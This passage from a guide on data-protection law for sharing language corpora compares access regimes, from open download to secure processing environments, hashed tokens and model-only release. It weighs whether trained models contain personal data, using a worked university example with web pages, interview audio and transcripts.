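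Even with willing users, sharing the corpus widely takes a lot of work. Suppose 500 institutions in 40 countries ask for the web corpus, and adequacy decisions cover the 150 applicants in ten of those countries. The university would need 350 signed contracts and an assessment of the law in 30 countries. Some of those assessments would probably find that the law doesn't protect the data adequately.

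To avoid transfer problems, corpus holders can make access from outside the EEA a separate decision, as the Language Bank of Finland does with its licence for using Donate Speech there. The holder of a web corpus could also publish page addresses without the text, much as The Stack v2 contained only file identifiers. This would export far less personal data, but some addresses contain names, and many of the pages will have changed or disappeared. A holder can also publish anonymous statistics openly and restrict the text to named institutions.

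A consortium has an easier task because it knows its members. The partners can attach the standard clauses to their consortium agreement, and an optional "docking clause" lets a new partner join later by completing the annexes and signing. The partners still have to assess each new country. If one partner is in a country where the clauses would not work, the others can keep the recordings in Europe and send that partner only the measurements it needs, provided these are anonymous.

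### The university's two transfers

The university should first check the Department of Commerce's public list to confirm that the US company's certification is active and covers this kind of data. If so, the university can send the smaller collection of pages under the Framework. The agreement should state the restrictions on the pages and provide that Module One applies automatically if the certification lapses or the Framework is no longer valid. If the company is not certified, the university needs Module One from the start, along with an assessment of US law. It should also ask whether the company's training falls under the GDPR and, if it does, look for the Commission's newer clauses. Transcripts from speakers who agree to commercial training would need the same arrangements, and the consent letter should name the United States.

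The Canadian university will need Module One for both the transcripts and the masked web pages. The clauses require the parties to choose the law and courts of an EU member state. The university's lawyers may object, but the parties cannot remove that requirement. The assessment should cover the province's privacy law, the powers of the Canadian security agencies, and whether somebody could obtain the transcripts through a freedom-of-information request to a public university. It should also record where the linguists store their files. If their university uses a US cloud service, the transcripts will be transferred to a second country, and the clauses on onward transfers will apply.

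## Choosing an access regime

The holder of a corpus has little control over what recipients do with their own copies. Instead of handing over copies, it can let people work on its own computers, publish directions for finding the text elsewhere, or release something made from the corpus, such as word counts or a trained model. None of these options supplies a legal basis, but the fewer people who can see the data, the easier it is to show that sharing it is necessary and that the interests of the people in it do not outweigh the reasons for sharing.

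### Seven forms of access

With an open download, anyone can take the files without saying who they are. In the simplest kind of gated access, users log in and accept terms, and software then releases the files. In a stricter kind, staff approve each named researcher. In a secure processing environment, researchers use the corpus on a controlled computer system and can take out only results that someone has checked.

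In the remaining forms, the holder does not share the text or audio. It may publish a list of web addresses or recording numbers, which recipients use to collect the content themselves. It may publish derived data, such as word counts, acoustic measurements or hashed tokens (words turned into short codes). Or it may train a model on the corpus and release only the model.

| Form | What it makes easier | What remains difficult | Reproducibility | Reach |
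|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Nothing in data-protection law | Justifying disclosure to everyone; recalling copies; transfers to unknown importers | High while the version stays online | Anyone |
| Login and acceptance of terms | Sending deletion notices; imposing conditions | False names and unread terms; transfers to many countries | High for registered users | Anyone who can register |
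| Approval of named researchers | Checking purpose, recipient and country in advance | Relying on promises once copies have left | High if the holder also approves later applicants | People with a research plan, and usually an institution |
| Secure processing environment | Deleting data for everyone at once; detecting misuse | Finding a legal basis; remote viewing from abroad, which is a transfer | High while the system runs | Limited by staff and computing power |
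| List of addresses or identifiers | Avoiding distribution of the content | Identifiers that name people; the recipient's own legal basis | Falls as sources change or disappear | Wide for web pages, none for unpublished interviews |
| Derived data | Possibly leaving the GDPR altogether, if the data are anonymous | Rare words and detailed measurements that identify people | Limited to analyses that the data allow | Anyone, if the data are anonymous |
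| Trained model only | Keeping the corpus itself private | Personal data that the model may contain | Others can test the model but not repeat its training | Anyone, if the holder publishes it |

### What large corpora ask of their users

Anyone can download Common Crawl's snapshots of the web without an account. Under its terms of use, users are responsible for respecting other people's rights in the pages. FineWeb, an English corpus made from those snapshots, is also open to download. It is covered by both an open database licence and Common Crawl's terms, and its page links to a form for reporting personal data. An open licence does not settle whether sharing a corpus complies with the GDPR, so a European university cannot treat these releases as proof that it may do the same.

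BigScience, the research collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM in 2022, restricted access to its corpus ROOTS, which held 1.6 terabytes of text in 59 languages. People who wanted the component datasets had to request access and accept the project's ethical charter. Everyone else could use a search tool that returned short passages and masked the personal data it detected. Outsiders could check whether the corpus contained a certain text without obtaining the rest. However, such a tool can also help someone looking for a particular person.

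Mozilla's Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, combines an open licence with a login. Mozilla waives copyright in the recordings, but since October 2025 it has distributed them through the Mozilla Data Collective, where users need an account and must promise not to try to identify the speakers. The copyright waiver alone would not give speakers that protection.

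European model projects have chosen different regimes. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) reports on eight interviews with people from such projects. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that trains models for European languages on existing web crawls, has committed to publishing everything openly, including its data. GPT-NL has promised to publish its code and data but not its model, which it offers under a free research licence or a paid commercial one. It needs the fees for further development, and assumes that Dutch competition law would not let it put a publicly funded model on the market for free. The promise of open data presumably covers only its public corpus, because publishers and other providers supplied the rest on negotiated terms.

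### The CLARIN archives

CLARIN, a European network of language archives, sorts its resources into three categories. Kielipankki's *CLARIN license categories*, a page from the Language Bank of Finland under its Finnish name, defines them as follows:

- **Public (PUB):** the archive may distribute the material publicly, because neither copyright nor data protection restricts this.
- **Academic (ACA):** researchers log in, for example with a university account, and may use the material for research without asking permission.
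- **Restricted (RES):** researchers log in and also apply to the rights holder, who may ask for a research plan.

Labels add further conditions, such as non-commercial use or no redistribution. CSC's *Rights and Licenses*, training material from Finland's national computing centre for science, describes the categories as coarse and advises users to read the actual licence as well. Two academic licences can have quite different requirements. One in the Oxford Text Archive's *Available Licences* requires users to state their organisation and intended use, while several others require no extra information.

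A corpus with personal data does not belong in the public category. The academic category suits it only if the holder can justify disclosure to every researcher with an account, whatever the project. That would be hard for life-story interviews, so they belong in the restricted category.

Even the standard terms for restricted access may not be enough. Version 0.9 of CLARIN's restricted licence requires a research plan and bans the distribution of copies, but it grants the right to use the material for as long as copyright lasts, normally until 70 years after the author's death. Because a speaker may withdraw consent at any time, a holder that uses this licence has to add a duty to delete, like the one in Donate Speech.

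An archive can offer different users different terms. CLARIN allows several licences for one resource, depending on the user's role or intended use. The depositor chooses the licences in an agreement with the archive, so a university that deposits its interviews still decides who can obtain them.

### Working on the data without taking a copy

CLARIN's academic and restricted licences both have an optional clause that forbids users from taking copies off a trusted centre's servers. With that clause, the archive operates much like a secure processing environment. SURF, which provides IT services to Dutch universities, runs one called SANE. In one version, researchers can see the data and work on them but cannot download them. In the other, they submit a program and never see the data.

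If the corpus stays on the holder's server and the midwife asks the holder to delete her post, the holder can remove it for every user at once. It can also log searches and notice if a linguist looks up one person's name. Viewing the corpus remotely from Canada is still a transfer. But if the Canadians submit a program that runs in the Netherlands, and staff release only anonymous results, no personal data reach Canada.

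Checking results takes time, especially when they contain text. Staff can quickly see that a table of verb frequencies contains no names, but if a linguist wants every sentence with a certain verb, someone has to read them all. If a project requests 30 such files and each takes 20 minutes to check, staff spend ten hours on them. Nobody can check a trained language model by reading it, so a holder that lets models leave the system has to test them for memorised text.

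### Publishing identifiers instead of content

Drabczyk and Tarkowski's interviewees said that copyright makes sharing difficult. HPLT, for example, spent €6 million refining Common Crawl data into 50 terabytes of clean text, and one interviewee was unsure whether the law allowed anyone to share it. Researchers have developed ways to publish their work without distributing the content, but solving a copyright problem may do little to protect the people whose personal data is in the corpus.

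Mohammadamini, Jaff and colleagues (2026), in *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation*, built a corpus from 1,696 recorded talks from TED and its local offshoots. It pairs 170 hours of English speech with Kurdish translations. TED's copyright policy prevents the team from sharing the recordings or any models trained on them, so they release only a list of talk identifiers. Some of the speakers are children, but the team concludes that using their voices raises no legal issues because it will not share any audio.

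That conclusion is too broad. Releasing only identifiers avoids disclosing the children's voices again, but the team still needed a legal basis to download the recordings, store them and train models on them. The team writes that the French adaptation of the GDPR allows automatic scraping for scientific purposes, but a scientific purpose alone is not a legal basis.

The identifiers can be personal data too, because each leads to a talk whose speaker the website names. Publishing them does little harm when the speakers chose to appear on a public stage. Publishing a list of web addresses labelled "posts by people with depression" would do much more harm, even if the list contained none of the posts' text.

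Sharing only identifiers also makes the experiment harder to repeat. The team cut the introductions from the recordings by hand, realigned speech and text, and used a speech recogniser to filter out about 4,000 faulty segments. Someone with only the talk numbers would have to redo much of this and might end up with a slightly different corpus.

Web pages can change or disappear. If 5% of the university's 10 million pages disappeared each year, about 7.7 million would remain after five years. This protects people who have deleted what they wrote. A list that points to copies in Common Crawl would be more stable but would protect them less.

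The recipient has to justify its own collection. A private company that scraped the listed pages to train a generative model would clearly fall within the scope of the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines. Sharing the list therefore leaves much of the legal work to the recipient, which may be less able to do it than the university.

### Hashed tokens

Linguists often want to share labels they have added to a text, such as which words are names, when they are not allowed to share the text itself. Amalvy, Labatut and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing*, publish the labels openly and replace each word with a code. They compute the code with a hash function, which always gives the same code for the same word and cannot be reversed. An attacker could still hash a whole dictionary and look up each code, so Amalvy and colleagues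 shorten the codes until many words share each one. With two-character codes, a word in their test novels shared its code with 118 others on average.

A user who owns a copy of the novel hashes it and aligns the resulting codes with the shared ones to match each label to its word. The copies need not be identical. When the user had a closely related edition, the method misaligned between 0.21% and 1.3% of the words. The error rate was higher for labelled names and other entities. In *Moby Dick*, it was 3.52% for these, compared with 0.82% for all words.

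The legal analysis by Amalvy and colleagues concerns copyright. Their method requires honest users to have the text already, so it would not help with unpublished interviews. It could work for web pages, but anyone who had the midwife's post could find it in the corpus and read the labels. If the university had marked "severe allergy" as a diagnosis, that label would be health data about her.

Someone who suspected that a certain post was in the corpus could also use the codes to check. A two-character code has 256 possible values. If all were equally common, the chance that ten words would match a given stretch of the corpus by accident would be one in 256¹⁰, or about one in 10²⁴. A match would therefore make it nearly certain that the post was in the corpus, which would reveal something sensitive if the corpus came from a patient forum.

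A language model might even recover unknown text. A two-character code supplies up to 8 bits of information about each word, while a good model's uncertainty about the next word of edited English is typically only four or five bits. A program that combined the codes with a model's predictions might reconstruct many ordinary sentences, though unusual names would be harder. Amalvy and colleagues argue that applying their method without a similar copy would produce a very different text, but their experiments measured alignment and did not test a dedicated attack with a modern language model. Shorter codes would give an attacker less information but cause more alignment errors. Until someone has tested such an attack, a holder should treat hashed interviews as personal data.

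### Word counts and shuffled sentences

Word counts are safer than hashed text if the holder leaves out rare items. The university could publish only words and phrases that occur on at least 20 different sites. This would remove most private telephone numbers and unusual surnames, but a name that 20 newspapers printed after a crime would remain. The holder still has to check the list, especially for longer phrases.

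Some archives share sentences in random order. The Oxford Text Archive lists an academic licence for shuffled data from the Czech National Corpus. Shuffling would separate the ferryman's sentences about the bridge from those about his quarrel with his brother, so a reader could not easily assemble his life story. This works only if the sentences carry no speaker code, and it does not protect someone who can be identified from a single sentence or a web search for it.

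Shuffled sentences are enough for many studies of word order, but not for research on how people tell stories or refer to something they said earlier.

### Whether a trained model contains personal data

A holder might keep the whole corpus private and publish only a language model trained on it. In *The Extent of Legal Control over Language Data*, Kelli, Tavast and colleagues (2019) asked where the restrictions on data end. Data-protection law obviously applies to a recorded phone call, but not to a fridge's voice control trained on a corpus containing that call. They thought that the law does not apply to most models either, because nobody can generally recreate personal data from them. A longer version, *The Impact of Copyright and Personal Data Laws* (Kelli, Tavast and colleagues, 2020), kept this conclusion but warned that it was not absolute, since models differ so much.

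Their definition of a model included dictionaries, word lists and frequency tables as well as neural networks. The conclusion applies better to a frequency table than to a large language model, which can sometimes repeat passages from its training text.

Kelli and colleagues made an exception for speech. They argued that if a synthetic voice sounds like an identifiable person, its maker is using that person's data, even though no fragment of the original recording remains in the model. They also discussed what a developer could do if it wants to sell or publish a model trained on recordings of people who consented only to research. The developer could ask for new consent or alter the voice so that it no longer resembles the speaker. It could also argue that a nameless voice is anonymous, or rely on legitimate interests, but they considered both legally risky.

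The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) sets out the authorities' common test for whether a model is anonymous. A model built to provide personal data from its training set, such as a voice generator adjusted to imitate a particular person, is never anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it meets the same standard as a dataset. For every person in the training data, there must be only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about them from the model itself, or that such data would appear in its answers, whether or not the user was looking for it.

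The form of release affects this test. A holder that runs the model on its own computers and only lets users send it questions can filter the answers and block suspicious requests. If the holder publishes the model for download, anyone can remove the filters and examine the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The EDPB wants the assessment to cover both direct access to the model and unintended disclosure.

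In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue that a language model is itself personal data if someone can retrieve personal data from it. In their view, the format does not matter. A digital photograph of someone is also personal data, even though a person cannot read the bytes in the file. Uploading the model to a platform, downloading it and training it further would then each be processing that needs a legal basis, and people could ask to have what the model contains about them erased.

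Erasing information from a model is difficult. Nolte and colleagues used an editing tool to change the surname that the language model GPT-J 6B gave for the US president. The edited model completed the test sentence with the new name but still gave the old one in response to a related question. If a holder edited out someone's illness, the model might still reveal it when a user phrased the question differently.

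The data-protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark took the opposite view. According to Nolte and colleagues, both authorities argued that training turns text into abstract mathematical representations and probability weights, and the Danish authority compared models to statistical reports. That comparison is reasonable for a small model that has learned general patterns, but not for a model that produces a private person's address in response to a simple question. The photograph comparison also has a weakness, because software can display the whole photograph, but nobody can open a language model and read any page they choose.

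The data users can extract from a model is therefore more informative than either comparison. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. At 0.1%, a model trained on the university's web corpus would retain the equivalent of 10,000 pages of text. Much of that might be cookie notices and other standard wording, but the university could not assume that all of it was harmless. The EDPB expects most models to need a thorough assessment. Nolte and colleagues take its opinion to imply that most models are personal data, but the opinion does not go that far.

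A model can pass an extraction test and still reveal personal data. Suppose the university tries to extract information about 1,000 randomly chosen people from its model and fails every time. The same attack could still succeed for up to about 0.3% of people (at 95% confidence). If the corpus mentioned a million people, that would be up to about 3,000, and the EDPB's standard applies to each one. A more powerful attack might succeed for more. Removing duplicates and masking personal data before training lower the risk, but a holder that publishes a large model should plan as if the GDPR applied to the model.

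Publishing only the model also does not make unlawful training lawful. If the model retains personal data and another organisation deploys it, the EDPB expects that organisation to check, in appropriate depth, whether the developer trained it lawfully. If the model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use, but an authority can still act against the developer for the training.

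### Whom a gate keeps out

Open-science advocates object that restricting access favours large institutions. A big AI company can crawl the web itself, and a well-funded university has lawyers and a data-protection officer to handle an application, but a retired linguist or a small firm may have neither. Approval on request can also fail because corpus holders may ignore e-mails or leave their jobs. Amalvy and colleagues call sharing on demand unreliable and consider public availability important for reproducible research. The projects that Drabczyk and Tarkowski studied already find that legal checks are hardest on research organisations and smaller laboratories. Speakers of smaller languages may lose too, because large companies have less reason to build good models for them.

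The privacy argument for requiring approval is that the people in the corpus bear a risk they did not choose. A speaker cannot take back her interview once strangers have downloaded it, and she gains little from small firms having access as well as large ones. Approval also lets the corpus holder reject an applicant who wants to find a particular person.

The strength of each side's argument depends on what the corpus adds to what people can already find. Restricting access to a web corpus does not stop a determined company from crawling the pages that are still online, but it does keep the university from distributing a ready-made, searchable collection that includes pages their authors have since deleted. Restricting access to unpublished interviews is much more effective, because only the university and its recipients have copies. The privacy argument is therefore stronger for the interviews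 than for ordinary web text about government services or gardening, where the open-science objection carries more weight.

A holder can also make access decisions fairer by publishing its criteria, deciding within a fixed period such as 30 days, charging nothing for research and having a second person review refusals. It should judge the project and its safeguards, not the fame of the institution. Kielipankki provides instructions for researchers who lack the usual academic accounts. A secure processing environment may be the most practical option for independent researchers, since they don't need their own secure storage. These measures cost money, and research funders could reasonably pay for them as they pay for the recordings.

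### A decision procedure

A holder can consider the forms in order of how much they disclose, and stop at the first that is enough for the recipient's purpose:

1. **Would anonymous derived data be enough?** If so, test them for anonymity and publish them.
2. **Can recipients lawfully collect the content themselves?** If so, consider a list of identifiers, after removing those that reveal names or sensitive facts.
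3. **Can they do the work on the holder's system?** If so, use a secure processing environment and check what leaves it.
4. **Do they need a copy?** If so, approve the recipient, purpose and country, and sign an agreement.
5. **Does the purpose require many users whom the holder cannot assess one by one?** If so, use a login and standard terms, but only if the legal basis covers everyone who could register.
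6. **Does the purpose require access for people who will not identify themselves?** An open download is then the only option, and the holder needs a legal basis for disclosure to everyone, including for any special-category data.

At each step, the holder still has to check the legal basis and any transfer. If it wants to publish a model, it should assess the model separately, because a model can disclose anything from general grammar to whole passages. The holder can use several forms of access for one corpus at once, for different users or different parts.

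### Access to the university's pages, audio and transcripts

For the web corpus, the university can publish counts of words and phrases that pass the 20-site threshold, once it has checked the list for names. The Canadian linguists need whole sentences and probably their context, so they can receive the masked pages after approval. The US company can have a copy of the smaller collection that seldom mentions people. If it also wants the forums, it could crawl them using the list of sites in the university's public notice, but it would have to justify that crawl itself. The university should not offer any of the full text as an open download.

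The audio should stay on a secure system in the Netherlands. Neither applicant needs it now. If the Canadians later study pronunciation, they could send a program that measures vowels and receive averages for groups of speakers. If they had to listen to the recordings, the university could give named researchers remote access under the standard contractual clauses.

The transcripts suit CLARIN's restricted category, with a duty to delete added to the licence. Before sending whole interviews, the university should ask whether shuffled sentences would be enough for the syntax study. If the linguists need to compare sentences by the same speaker, shuffled sentences without speaker codes would not work, and the university can give them the full transcripts under the data-use agreement. The US company should get only the transcripts of speakers who consent to commercial training.

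If the university trains a language model on the web corpus, it should first offer the model through an interface it controls. It can then filter the answers and respond to complaints while it tests for memorised text. Publishing the model for download would be as hard to reverse as publishing the pages.
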